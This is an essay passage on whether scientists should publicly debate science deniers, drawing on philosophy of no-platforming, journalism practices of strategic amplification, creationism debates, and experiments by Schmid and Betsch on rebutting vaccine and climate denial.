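McCormick and Fantl are discussing private conversations, and most of their disagreement disappears in a public debate. Nobody would have expected Hotez to go on Rogan's show to be persuaded, so he would have deceived no one by arriving with his mind made up. He didn't need to convince Kennedy, either. In a passage of the book that McCormick quotes, Fantl says that society benefits from hearing both sides whether or not the speakers are willing to change their minds, and perhaps benefits more when they aren't.

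So Fantl's argument has little bearing on the ceding argument. It concerns what Hotez should believe when he hears Kennedy, and someone who wanted the debate could agree with all of it. Rogan's undecided listeners don't know that vaccines are safe, so they aren't entitled to disregard Kennedy, and Hotez's knowledge doesn't help them unless he or someone else shares it with them.

### What an invitation tells the audience

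In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy offers an argument for refusing that concerns the audience. No-platforming means keeping someone from contributing to a public debate because of their views. It includes measures that go beyond refusing to reply, such as cancelling speeches, but Levy's reasoning also applies to an organiser who never invites the speaker and, with some adjustment, to an expert who won't share a stage with them.

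Levy distinguishes evidence about a subject from higher-order evidence, which concerns how reliable a person or belief is. Suppose you and a friend split a restaurant bill. You work out that you each owe £34, and she gets £36. If you are about equally good at arithmetic, you should become less sure of your answer, although you have learned nothing new about the prices. If the sum is difficult and she has a doctorate in mathematics, you should probably accept her figure.

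An invitation to speak is evidence of the speaker's credibility. The organisers have chosen one person from many possible speakers, which suggests that they think the person competent and sincere. The strength of this evidence depends on the venue. Anyone can stand on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner, so speaking there adds no credibility. Levy thinks that being on Netflix gave a little credibility to *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary claiming that root-canal treatment causes cancer, and that an invitation to a university or a TED conference gives far more.

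Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, argues that a university's invitation is genuine evidence of a speaker's credibility, so listeners who take her more seriously because of it are reasoning well. If she is wrong, the university has misled them.

Levy adds that rebutting the speaker doesn't undo this. Suppose a university invites a climate-change sceptic. An audience member may refute her that night, or a second speaker may do so the following week, but the university still chose her. The invitation becomes weaker evidence if people learn that she gave the university a large donation, that she is the dean's cousin, or that the oil industry pays her. Pointing out such facts is a personal attack, which supporters of open debate usually dislike because it doesn't address the argument, but Levy thinks it is often the appropriate response.

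He probably overstates this for the people in the room. A speaker who can't answer an elementary question about her own subject shows that she isn't very competent, which is also higher-order evidence. His point is stronger for the much larger number of people who will hear only that she spoke there.

A host can also make clear that an invitation isn't an endorsement. When President Ahmadinejad of Iran spoke at Columbia University, its president, Lee Bollinger, attacked him in his introduction for suppressing individual freedoms, denying the Holocaust and supporting terrorism. Stoutenburg uses this example against Fantl, who thinks universities shouldn't invite speakers whose views they know to be false and demeaning, partly because a host has to treat a guest with respect. The example works at least as well against Levy, because anyone who heard Bollinger would have had trouble concluding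 that Columbia vouched for his guest. But few hosts are willing to introduce a guest this way, and few guests would come if they expected it.

Levy's argument applies less directly to Hotez, because Rogan had already given Kennedy three hours on his show. Kennedy had gained whatever credibility the show could give him before anyone challenged Hotez to a debate. Hotez could withhold only his own credibility. If he had agreed, he would have suggested that a leading vaccine scientist considered Kennedy worth answering in person.

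His refusal also gave people something to interpret. In the comments under Levy's article, a reader complained that speakers who lose a platform present themselves as brave dissidents. Levy admitted the risk was real, and that a refused speaker can use the refusal as higher-order evidence in their own favour. He thought it was partly an empirical question which risk is larger, and that the answer may vary by issue. His argument is about what audiences can reasonably infer, and he doesn't measure what they actually infer.

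This concession matters because it means Levy and his opponents agree that an audience draws conclusions from what an expert does, apart from anything the expert says. The trouble comes when experts decide case by case whom to debate, because both sides' conclusions depend on the expert being selective. A scientist who debated everyone who asked would confer little distinction on any opponent, and a scientist known never to hold such debates reveals nothing about a particular opponent by declining.

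In the more recent *Refusing debate*, Levy (2025) recognises powerful reasons for free speech but denies that they require every topic to be open, or that a topic open in one forum must be equally open in another. Universities teach, do research and take part in civil society, and these roles can conflict. He accepts that some arguments for open speech may show that no-platforming has drawbacks, which people then have to weigh in each case.

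Unlike Fantl's argument, this one gives a reason to doubt the ceding argument's fourth premise, that your reply would do less harm than your silence, in cases where replying means sharing a stage. It has much less force against a critical book or article. These also single out one target from many, but readers can see at once that the author isn't recommending the target as an authority.

### Gould, Dawkins and the creationists

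Biologists were arguing about this long before Levy wrote. The National Center for Science Education's *Creation-Evolution Debates* (1982) describes opponents of creationism as divided over whether to debate creationists, with the biochemist Maxine Singer among those who had recently spoken out against doing so.

The best-known refusal came from Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould, the two most famous evolutionary biologists of their day. *Kim Sterelny's Dawkins vs. Gould* (Finkelman, 2008) recounts that Phillip Johnson, the law professor who founded the intelligent design movement, announced in April 2001 that he wouldn't debate every ambitious Darwinist who asked. His opponents had to put "a significant figure at risk", meaning Dawkins, Gould or someone of similar stature. Dawkins drafted an open letter for himself and Gould to sign, saying that they would continue their own work on evolution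 and occasionally take on the more demanding task of debating each other.

Johnson's announcement is fairly good evidence that he wanted the standing a famous opponent would bring, since any competent biologist could have tested his arguments. It doesn't show that audiences would have been impressed. Johnson was also turning down most potential opponents, apparently without thinking he was conceding anything to them.

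Dawkins has given the same reason for years. In a radio interview quoted in *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won't Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009), on Stephen C. Meyer's website, he said that a scientist who shares a platform with a creationist gives creationism "a kind of respectability". In The Christian Post's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists*, he credited Gould with observing that creationists have won the moment you agree to a debate. In *One Side Can Be Wrong* (2005), Dawkins and Coyne applied the idea to schools, arguing that teaching "both sides" in biology class would recognise intelligent design as science before its supporters had made one good point. They also answered its supporters' main arguments, including the one from gaps in the fossil record. So Dawkins refused to share a platform but engaged in print, as Hotez did later.

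Other people objected to the debates because scientists tended to lose them. After watching debates for many years, Scott wrote in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994) that clear successes for the evolution side were "few and far between". The Talk.Origins Archive's *Debating Creationists* summarises her reasons, which include audiences full of the creationist's supporters, a subject too complex for a short debate, and simple claims that take a long time to refute. Some creationists also trained for the debates. The National Center for Science Education's *Winning the Creation Debate* (2004) describes a workshop on how to beat evolutionists, given in Atlanta by the creationist Duane Gish. His institute later sold it as a set of six videotapes.

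The creationists used the refusals against the scientists who made them. Meyer's website called Dawkins's reply "weak sauce". In *Desperate the Discovery Institute begs my readers to ask me to debate* (2013), the biologist Jerry Coyne recorded that the Discovery Institute, the main organisation behind intelligent design, had urged his readers to press him to debate, and that one of its writers had wondered whether Darwinists were united in a wish "to run from any fair fight". Levy admits that refusing has this drawback. It is unknown how much these attacks influenced people who weren't already creationists.

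The refusals didn't stop the debates either. Hart (2016), in *Mapping the Creation-Evolution Debate in Public Life*, examined thirty years of them because they had played a key role in the creationist movement. If that is right, Gould and Dawkins were correct that creationists gained from debating. The debates continued because other people kept agreeing to take part. Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, agreed with Gould and Dawkins that there was no real scientific debate to hold, but debated the creationist Kent Hovind anyway. The journalist Chris Mooney, in Discover's *Eight Days to Go More on Jonathan Wells*, called such debates a dirty job that someone had to do, and said he couldn't fairly criticise scientists for failing to engage if he didn't do so himself.

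When the best-known experts refuse, their replacement may be less suited to the job. Critics said this about Bill Nye, a television science presenter who debated the creationist Ken Ham in 2014. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bill Nye vs. Ken Ham*, Coyne warned that the event would lend Ham credibility, and the anthropologist Greg Laden pointed out that Nye was neither an expert on evolution nor an experienced debater. Afterwards, The Bible and Interpretation's *A Commentary on the Bill Nye, Ken Ham Televised Debate* judged that Nye had clearly won in the view of scientifically literate people. It also reported that the evangelist Pat Robertson had called the idea of a 6,000-year-old creation nonsense. But scientifically literate viewers weren't the ones who needed persuading, and Robertson's remark doesn't show that the debate changed his mind.

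Karen Bartelt, who debated a creationist in 1998, preferred to change the format. She describes her audience as three-quarters fundamentalist, and her opponent later sold a heavily edited tape of the debate. In the National Center for Science Education's *Debates* (2004), she recommends either a written exchange online, where both sides have time to check claims and link to sources, or separate presentations, with the scientist preferably speaking second. Either would reduce the problems Scott described, and separate presentations would also avoid most of the appearance of a contest between equals. In December 1993, Bartelt had offered to present the evidence for evolution to the students of Peoria Christian School. Eleven years later the school still hadn't accepted, and she concluded that its staff didn't want to know. Dawkins's opponents interpreted him in much the same way.

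## The case for answering selectively

Bartelt's written exchanges and separate presentations fall between live debate and silence. Several philosophers and media researchers think people should decide case by case whether to reply, and should choose the form of the reply just as carefully.

### Whom and what to answer

McCormick would talk to a friend drawn into QAnon, but she doesn't recommend talking to everyone. She suggests considering four factors: the believer's background and motives, how pernicious the belief is, how likely it is to spread, and your relationship to the believer. Her friend is a good candidate because the two are close and the friend has generally been open to rational discussion. A Holocaust denier, by contrast, may not believe the claim and may make it to express and support hatred. McCormick thinks there is less reason to engage with someone who lies or argues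 in bad faith. She does allow a rude public rebuke, but to support the people under attack rather than to change anyone's mind.

Background, motives and relationship mostly affect whether the believer might be open to change. Health officials make a similar judgement about vaccines. Heinemeier (2017) told a vaccination conference that hesitant people have a moderate to high probability of changing, people who refuse vaccines a low one, and vocal deniers a very low one or none. She was presenting WHO's advice for health authorities, *How to respond to vocal vaccine deniers in public* (2017). The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summarises the guide's first rule as remembering that the public is your audience. The denier won't change, and trying to convert them could worry other listeners.

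In public, then, McCormick's first factor has to apply to the listeners as well as the speaker. It may be worth answering a vocal denier in front of several hundred hesitant parents, even if answering the same person with no one else listening is hardly worth the time.

How pernicious a belief is and how easily it could spread are harder to use as criteria, because each can favour either answering or ignoring it. A dangerous idea that spreads easily does more damage if nobody answers it, but also if a reply brings it to new people. One option is to wait. First Draft, an organisation that tracks misleading messages, decides which to correct and which to ignore by how likely they are to spread, according to Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am*. This avoids publicising a rumour that would have died out anyway, but risks answering late when the forecast is wrong.

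### From strategic silence to strategic amplification

Journalists have long faced this problem because they choose every day what a large audience will hear about. In *Stop the Presses?*, Donovan and boyd use "strategic silence" to mean editorial discretion for the public good. They examine suicide and white violence, two subjects on which careless coverage does harm.

More than 100 studies have found that suicides rise after widespread coverage of a high-profile suicide, a pattern known as the Werther effect, Nieman Lab reports. News organisations respond by withholding details that might encourage copycats. But stories of hope and recovery can apparently help. One researcher linked them to about 245 fewer suicides than in previous years, though the study was observational and couldn't establish the cause. If such stories do save lives, saying nothing about suicide isn't the safest policy.

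The evidence from press coverage of white supremacist groups is more mixed. In 1921 the New York World investigated the Ku Klux Klan and printed a picture of its secret membership application. Thousands of readers tore out the form and used it to join, according to a historian cited by Nieman Reports. Some Black newspapers of the time preferred what they called dignified silence, but AAIHS's *The Black Press and the Ku Klux Klan* describes a fierce debate among them over whether to report on the Klan. In the 1960s Jewish groups persuaded some local papers to ignore the American Nazi Party, and Donovan and boyd say it recruited fewer members in those places. A journalist in Columbia Journalism Review recalls that newsrooms in the 1970s likewise chose not to cover the Klan.

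The World could have run the same investigation without the picture of the application form. Readers would have learned as much about the Klan, and recruits would have had nothing to fill in. So even the best-known example of coverage helping extremists is a better argument for careful reporting than for silence.

boyd (2018), in *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, explained why she and Donovan stopped using the old name. However much they stressed the word "strategic", journalists heard "silence" and were outraged. A newspaper publisher told her that the Pentagon regularly asks him not to publish things, and that his job is to make sure the public hears what it needs to. She agreed with him. But she pointed out that he calls his lawyers and checks every detail before defying the Pentagon, and she wanted editors to take similar care when a story might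 serve extremists. "Strategic amplification" means choosing deliberately what to give attention to and how to present it.

boyd's main example is a man who drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto in 2018. Reporters connected him with "incels", an online subculture of men who blame women for their loneliness, and searches for the word increased twentyfold in a day. She argues that reporters could have described the hatred of women behind the attack without printing a term that led readers to incel forums. She compares printing it to giving out a phone number for joining the Klan.

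Denying a claim can have the same effect. After mass shootings in the United States, conspiracy theorists said that the witnesses on television were "crisis actors". boyd thinks the theorists wanted journalists to deny this, because people who distrust the press would then look up the phrase and find videos prepared for them. She says searches did rise after the denials, though that doesn't show how many searchers were persuaded.

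But if everyone avoided the phrase, people who had already heard it would search for it and find only the conspiracy theorists' material. boyd herself warns that when nobody writes a rebuttal of Holocaust denial, anyone who searches for whether the Holocaust happened will find the deniers. Her advice makes most sense if it means that a front page or broadcast should leave the phrase out, while a page or video that people find only by searching for the phrase should answer it.

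Other journalists object that omitting information also does harm. Mark Follman of Mother Jones told Nieman Reports that if the media don't say who opened fire on a crowd, people with an agenda will. After a student killed nine people at an Oregon college in 2015, right-wing websites called him a Muslim, although he had described himself as nonreligious. The ceding argument seems right here, because the public urgently wanted a fact that reporters could supply. Reporting on killers has also exposed official failures. Journalists looking into a 2017 church shooting in Texas discovered that the Air Force had failed to report a conviction that should have barred the gunman from buying guns.

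Follman prefers to call the new approach "strategic diminishment", which means keeping the perpetrator in the story but giving him less of it. Wire services and newspapers can agree on such habits through professional codes, as they largely did for reporting on suicide, but those codes don't bind anyone else. When Terry Jones, a Florida pastor with about fifty followers, threatened to burn the Quran in 2010, most national media ignored him at first. Bloggers and smaller outlets covered him until the larger ones felt they had to.

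### Replies that stop short of a debate

Experts who aren't newspaper editors can also apply boyd's main idea, by answering a claim without publicising the person who makes it. When the radio network NPR examined how the gunman in a Las Vegas shooting had modified his rifles, it never used his name, because the policy question didn't depend on who he was. A vaccine scientist can likewise answer the autism claim without naming the people who spread it. This works badly if the speaker's identity is part of the evidence, as when a listener needs to know that an oil company is paying a climate sceptic.

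In *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?*, Lepoutre (2019) draws on a theory from the philosophers Mary Kate McGowan and Robert Simpson that the order of speech and reply also matters, because it is easier to make an idea a topic of conversation than to make it stop being one. Suppose police officers are listing known thieves who might have stolen the sheriff's hat. Accusing the deputy would seem out of place until someone suggests an inside job, which makes him a suspect everyone may discuss. Insisting that he didn't do it keeps him under discussion. Trying to undo such an effect by talking is, in McGowan's comparison, like trying to unring a bell.

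Lepoutre's remedy is "positive counterspeech", which means asserting a truth incompatible with the falsehood instead of denying the falsehood directly. If the wind blew the hat into a river, saying so clears the deputy without mentioning him. Similarly, a scientist could start with what researchers know about the origins of autism and mention vaccines later, if at all. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) mention a subtler version in *Counterspeech*, in which a speaker credits some discovery with making vaccines so safe, which takes their safety for granted.

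The philosopher Rachel Fraser doubts the theory behind this. She argues that an idea's prominence is a poor explanation for why replies to it fail. If she is right, a reply that avoids mentioning the idea may fail for the same reasons as a denial. Positive replies are also limited when the audience already knows the accusation. A parent who has just heard three hours about thimerosal wants to know about thimerosal, and may see a general talk on autism as evasion.

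A third possibility is to warn people before they hear the claim. Cepollaro and colleagues call this inoculating an audience, and experiments have tested how well it works. It suits the problem Hotez had with Kennedy. A scientist who expects the accusation to move from one ingredient to another can tell listeners so in advance, so that each change counts against the accuser. But the scientist has to guess which claims are coming, and a wrong guess introduces listeners to a suspicion they might never have heard otherwise.

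Finally, you can leave the reply to someone better placed. The FrameWorks Institute's first piece of advice to health workers is "know your limits", because facing an eloquent denier in public takes more than knowledge of vaccines. An NPR interview with Jason Kessler, who organised the 2017 white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville, shows the danger of a weak reply. Kessler cited the writer Charles Murray and said that science showed Black people to be the least intelligent race. The host replied only, "Charles Murray? Really?" NPR's public editor thought the network could defend running the interview but not its failure to challenge Kessler with facts.

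Trust matters as much as skill. Cepollaro and colleagues point out that fact-checkers are unlikely to correct a false belief among people who don't trust them, and that in a highly polarised society there may be no one whom everyone trusts. The best person to respond therefore depends on the audience, and may well be someone less distinguished than Hotez.

Fatigue is another reason to leave an argument to someone else. In *Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish*, an AI safety researcher describes being too tired to keep explaining the dangers of AI to newcomers, and watching gratefully while a younger campaigner did it. The researcher thinks silence is acceptable if you can let someone else speak. People who speak have to be more open to debate if they want others to spend money or resources, and the researcher suspects that making bold claims and then ignoring careful replies wastes people's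 time. Pielke's complaint about Hotez was similar, although a duty to answer critics doesn't settle which of them to answer or where.

### A rule for accepting or declining

Suppose someone invites you to face an opponent at an event. The choice depends on four quantities:

- d0, the harm to each listener if nobody replies
- d1, the harm to each listener if you reply
- g, the proportion by which your reply enlarges the audience
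- q, the chance that your refusal stops the event

If N people would have listened without you, replying leads to a total harm of N(1 + g)d1. Refusing leads to no harm if the event collapses and to Nd0 if it goes ahead, so the expected harm is (1 − q)Nd0. The size of the audience cancels out, and refusing is better when

q > 1 − (1 + g)d1/d0.

All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | d0 | d1 | g | Refusing is better if q exceeds |
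|---|---|---|---|---|
| You would reply well | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| You would also draw half as many listeners again | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| You would reply badly | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Listeners would treat your refusal as an admission | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the first row, a good debater should refuse only if refusing is more likely than not to prevent the event. In the second row, the case for appearing is weaker because the debater draws extra listeners, who suffer some harm and would otherwise have heard nothing. If appearing increased the audience by more than 150%, refusing would be better even if the event were certain to go ahead.

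In practice q is often small because other people want the place. If the organiser has three substitutes, each with an even chance of accepting independently, the event collapses only when all three decline, so q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. With many substitutes, q approaches zero, and the choice depends only on whether (1 + g)d1 is less than d0. It also matters who the substitute is. If an ally would reduce the harm per listener to 5, your refusal does much less harm than the table suggests, and an ally who would reduce it to 3 should go instead of you.

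Rogan had already interviewed Kennedy on his show and had invited him back, so Hotez had almost no chance of keeping him off the air by declining. By this rule, Hotez's decision depended on how much he would enlarge the audience. If his presence had doubled it, he would have had to cut the harm per listener by more than half to reduce the total harm. Johnson, by contrast, said he would debate only somebody of Dawkins's or Gould's stature, so their refusal could prevent that debate, whatever other biologists did elsewhere.

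The rule also lets us compare a debate with a written rebuttal. If an article reached a fifth of Kennedy's listeners and did them as much good as a debate would, the average harm would fall from 10 under silence to 8.8, compared with 4 after a debate. The debate would still be better unless it enlarged the audience by more than 120%. This calculation puts numbers on The Daily Beast's objection to Hotez's books, which depends entirely on how few of Rogan's listeners would read one.

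Someone who favours debating may think even this is too pessimistic, because listeners could leave better informed than they arrived. In that case d1 is negative, refusing is never better, and a record audience is a reason to debate. Much of the disagreement over Kennedy was about whether d1 was positive or negative. The rule can't settle that, and it leaves out effects beyond the event, such as the standing an opponent gains from debating a famous scientist.

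### Mistaking an honest opponent for a dishonest one

McCormick's first factor is motive, which outsiders often get wrong. In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis (2023) argues that people should mostly stop trying to sort opponents by motive. He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent reasons, and thinks that nearly everyone does, usually without noticing. If he is right, refusing to talk to people with hidden motives would rule out almost everyone.

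Davis's evidence is that people agree quickly when they only want the answer. If you think a concert is on Thursday and a friend who has just checked the website says Friday, you change your mind at once. Disagreements that last for years don't look like this, so Davis infers that the people in them usually want something besides the answer. He imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist arguing before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds sad. The owner wants to build on a wetland and the environmentalist wants to stop it, and they discuss the birds only because the regulator's job is to protect birds.

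One reader objected that honest people can also disagree because they start from different assumptions. That seems right, and many pairs of people have no website they both trust. Davis's definition of bad faith is very broad. If bad faith requires both a hidden purpose and an unwillingness to be corrected, the factory owner isn't guilty of it so long as he would accept a sound study of the birds.

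Davis recommends replying to what people say and treating their motives as off-topic. If they keep dodging, he would name a specific motive instead of accusing them of "bad faith", because they can answer a specific accusation. *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) puts more weight on speaking up. It argues that people must be free to point out publicly when someone's behaviour systematically distorts a discussion, whatever that person feels.

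Pointing out a pattern is safer than diagnosing a motive, but the pattern can still mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of dishonest critics of vaccines change their accusation when someone answers it, while only 20% of honest ones do. If one critic in ten is dishonest, then among 1,000 critics, 80 dishonest people and 180 honest people will shift. Anyone who treats shifting as proof of dishonesty will misjudge about 69% of those who shift. Among professional campaigners, where perhaps half are dishonest, the same test would be wrong only 20% of the time. A test that works tolerably well on Kennedy could therefore be unfair to a parent at a school meeting.

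If you mistake a dishonest campaigner for an honest one, you may lose some time and give him some credibility, but if you mistake an honest doubter for a dishonest one, you lose a person who might have changed their mind. Others with the same doubt see how they would be treated if they voiced it, and you lose the chance to find out whether the doubter was right. Wikipedia's *Postulate absence of malice*, an essay for the site's editors, says that someone you attack personally will probably assume bad faith in return, which makes the dispute worse. It advises editors to look for an innocent explanation of a bad edit and to state it openly, since it might be true.

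Questioning motives can still persuade people. Cepollaro and colleagues imagine ten people who believe that dieting has no health benefits. An attack on the speaker's credibility convinces nine of them to drop the belief without understanding why it is false. Data convince only five, but those five do understand. They leave open which result is better. Mill would have worried about the nine, because their new opinion depends on distrusting one man, and they might abandon it if they heard the same claim from somebody they liked.

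The safest reason to refuse an invitation to debate is one that would hold even if the opponent were honest. Offit's objection to settling scientific questions by debate is one such reason. Hotez's objection to moving goalposts depends more on the opponent, but it too can hold without any judgement about motives.

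## What an audience believes when nobody replies

When an expert declines a debate, even for a good reason, the audience hears only one speaker. The third premise of the ceding argument is that listeners will then move towards that speaker's view. Researchers can test this by choosing at random which listeners hear a reply.

Schmid and Betsch, two researchers at the University of Erfurt in Germany, did this in six online experiments, reported in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019). They analysed the answers of 1,773 people, most of whom they had told about a made-up disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it. Participants then heard or read a radio discussion in which a Mr Miller argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine until it is 100% safe, and that the health authorities couldn't be trusted.

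One group got no reply to Miller. The other three got an advocate for science, Mr Smith, who answered him in one of these ways:

- **Topic rebuttal:** Smith gave facts about the subject, such as that independent laboratories check every batch of the vaccine.
- **Technique rebuttal:** Smith exposed the misleading method of argument. Demanding 100% safety is an "impossible expectation", since neither aspirin nor heart surgery meets it.
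- **Both:** Smith named the method and gave the facts.

Before and after the discussion, everyone rated their intention to get the vaccine and, except in the first experiment, their attitude to it. The fifth experiment used climate change instead, and its denier argued that animals can adapt to a warmer climate because squirrels in the Yukon had begun to give birth earlier in the year.

### How much the missing reply cost

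The table shows the average change in intention, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | People | No reply | One kind of rebuttal | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. German students, audio | 112 | −19.9 | −8.3 | −5.6 |
| 2. German public | 164 | −17.0 | −9.7 | −0.7 |
| 3. German public | 201 | −15.5 | −7.1 | −4.2 |
| 4. Americans | 227 | −12.1 | −5.1 | −3.0 |
| 5. Climate change, Germany | 148 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
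| 6. Americans | 921 | −13.4 | −2.5 | −2.6 |

In all five vaccine experiments, intention to vaccinate fell most among people who heard Miller without a rebuttal. Based on these averages, a rebuttal prevented about 60% to 80% of that fall.

Schmid and Betsch combine the experiments using Hedges' g, which divides a difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people). Attitudes fell by 0.32 and intentions by 0.21 across all groups, including those who heard a reply. An advocate's presence made a difference of 0.49 for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average person who heard a reply kept more of their original view than about 70% of those who heard none.

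In the climate experiment, unlike the others, the denier had little effect on anyone's intentions, although he lowered attitudes slightly. Betsch told Scientific American's *How to Debate a Science Denier* that climate denial is uncommon in Germany and that she would expect a different result in the United States. That is plausible, but the experiment also shows that silence does little harm with some audiences, because they don't move towards the only speaker they hear.

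Technique rebuttal reduced the harm to both attitudes and intentions by 0.31. Topic rebuttal worked about as well on intentions (0.33) but less consistently on attitudes (0.21). In the second experiment, people who heard only the facts ended up with slightly worse attitudes than people who heard no reply, though the gap was small enough to be chance. The researchers detected no added benefit from using both kinds of rebuttal. People who heard both did slightly better in each of the first five experiments, but that advantage disappeared in the sixth, which was by far the largest.

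Technique rebuttal can save time, because a speaker doesn't need to know every study on thimerosal. Schmid and Betsch draw on World Health Organization guidance that sorts vaccine denial into five techniques: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, misrepresentation or false logic, and selective use of evidence. An advocate could prepare one answer for each and reuse it when someone blames a different ingredient. However, the vaccine experiments tested only two of the five, and the climate experiment tested two others.

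Nobody knows why the rebuttals worked. The researchers checked whether listeners had found Miller less persuasive, thought his arguments weaker, or become more aware that he was trying to influence them, but none of these explained the effect. If anything, people who heard Smith expose Miller's technique in the third experiment became slightly less aware of being persuaded.

### Why the same results also support refusing

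Schmid and Betsch say that in five of the six experiments, the discussion left people with a lower opinion of vaccination than they had started with, even when Smith answered competently. They conclude that an advocate shouldn't expect too much from a debate, and that refusing is better if it would get the debate cancelled. They also accept that an expert may have to stay away for personal safety or because the format isn't serious.

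So the experiments best support the ceding argument only when the event will go ahead anyway. They also held the size of the audience fixed, whereas Rogan promised Hotez a record one. Under the rule for accepting invitations, preventing 60% of the harm justifies appearing unless the audience grows by more than 150%. But in the second experiment, the rebuttals prevented only about a quarter of the fall in attitudes, so an audience just over a third larger would have cancelled the benefit.

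The evidence that an answered debate does net harm is weaker than the evidence that a reply helps. People were assigned at random to hear Smith or not, so the difference between the groups is almost certainly due to him. But everyone heard Miller, so the estimate of net harm compares each person's intention before and after the discussion, without a control group that heard nothing. The Americans began with an average intention of about 80 out of 100, which left more room to fall than to rise, and a few might have given a lower number the second time anyway. This could explain much of a fall of two or three points, but could hardly explain a fall of thirteen.

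### The backfire effect

Another reason people give for refusing is that a correction can backfire, leaving those who hear it believing the misconception more strongly. Schmid and Betsch cite earlier studies that reported this backfire effect among people who doubted vaccine safety and among American conservatives hearing about climate change.

They looked for the effect in those groups and didn't find it. In the sixth experiment, either rebuttal alone prevented a drop in intention of about 15 points among the more conservative half of the sample, compared with 6 or 7 points among the more liberal half. People with low confidence in vaccines also tended to benefit more than people with high confidence. One reason may be that Miller had done more damage in these groups, so a reply could prevent more of it.

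These subgroup results are tentative, as the researchers acknowledge. The German samples showed no such pattern by political view. The American samples also included few people likely to attend a talk to cheer a denier. Anyone above 37.5 on a 0-to-100 scale counted as conservative, so that group included moderates. The study therefore gives little reason to fear backfire among undecided listeners, but we can't learn much from it about an audience like Bartelt's, which she described as three-quarters fundamentalist.

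Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that researchers had perhaps been "overselling the backfire effect". According to the magazine, newer work suggested that the effect may be limited to certain cases, such as when a correction challenges someone's basic beliefs about how society should work. The fear that a reply will strengthen the belief it attacks is therefore a poor general reason for silence. These experiments couldn't show whether a reply spreads the belief to new people, because every participant heard Miller.

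### How a real debate would differ

The scripts favoured Smith because he answered both of Miller's arguments and Miller never got to respond. Kennedy would have responded to Hotez. Hotez feared that he would always be one false claim behind, but a scientist who speaks last on every point doesn't have that problem. The results therefore apply more directly to a written rebuttal, or to Bartelt's separate presentations with the scientist second, than to a three-hour podcast debate.

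Smith also made no mistakes, whereas Scott had spent years watching creationists beat real scientists. But even a scripted reply can go wrong. In their third experiment, Schmid and Betsch ended the technique rebuttal by calling Miller's claims "not tenable". Listeners rated Smith's character lower after this version than after the other two, and the technique rebuttal had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the line sounded too dismissive and replaced it with a recommendation of the vaccine.

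Later experiments give some reason to doubt that explanation. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, showed 3,226 Americans social media arguments about vaccination or genetically modified food, and varied how hostile the two sides were. Hostility had trivial to small effects on how persuasive either side was. The experiments also repeated the main finding in a different medium, as readers' attitudes fell by about half a standard deviation when nobody answered a denier's posts.

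Real listeners are also more distracted than these participants, and someone half-listening to a podcast while driving may miss the reply. Schmid and Betsch left out 429 of the 2,202 people who finished the experiments, mostly because they took too little or too much time or failed a simple question about the topic of the discussion. When the researchers included them, the rebuttals still helped, but a little less.

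We don't know what people did afterwards. Nobody can get vaccinated against dysomeria, so the researchers had to ask about intentions, and people often fail to act on those. The climate experiment included one choice with money at stake, which was whether to give a possible €15 prize to an environmental organisation. Neither the denier nor the replies detectably changed how many participants chose to give.

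The experiments also don't show why intention to get vaccinated fell by about 12 to 20 points in the group that heard no reply. Listeners might have accepted Miller's arguments because they heard nothing against them, or they might have taken the absence of a reply as a sign that experts had none, as Musk did with Hotez.

### Whether the effect lasts

All these measurements came immediately after the discussion. In the third experiment, Schmid and Betsch also invited people back a week later, but selective dropout skewed the comparison. Among people who had heard no reply, those who didn't return had lost 25 points of intention in the first session, while those who returned had lost 12. Among people who had heard both kinds of rebuttal, those who didn't return had lost about 1 point, and those who returned had lost about 6.

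At the time of the discussion, silence did about 11 points more damage than a double rebuttal in the full sample, but only about 6.5 points more among the people who later returned. Any comparison a week later would have made silence look less harmful than it was. The researchers published the data but chose not to analyse them.

Researchers have done more work on how long inoculation, or warning people in advance, protects them. According to *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, earlier research found no significant loss of protection after one week, though some researchers think it can begin to fade within two weeks. Protection lasts longer if people receive a booster that refreshes their memory. The effect of a rebuttal may fade in much the same way, but a study of warnings can't establish that. How quickly Miller's own influence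 fades also matters. If listeners forget him within a month, leaving him unanswered does little long-term harm, unless he is back on the air every week.

### Warning the audience and outnumbering the denier

A broadcaster can change what an audience believes even when the expert's answers stay the same. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested two ways of doing this in three laboratory experiments with 887 students, reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. Both were meant to counter false balance, the practice of giving two positions equal time when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one.

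The students watched a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine. In some versions three advocates for science faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier. The advocates either rebutted the denier or did not reply. In the second and third experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance, while the others read a neutral text about data protection.

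Again the denier did damage in every experiment, and a rebuttal reduced it. Outnumbering him didn't reduce it further. In the first two experiments only one person on each side spoke, so the extra advocates only showed which side had more support. In the third, everyone spoke, with the same arguments divided among more people, and there was still no benefit. A profession that wants to divide the work of replying therefore shouldn't expect much from sending five people to the same broadcast, and may do more good by having them answer five different ones.

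If listeners assume that experts with a good answer would give it, five silent experts should look worse than three. In the first experiment, the silent majority seemed to do slightly more harm than the balanced panel, but the difference could easily have been chance, and the two larger experiments didn't confirm it.

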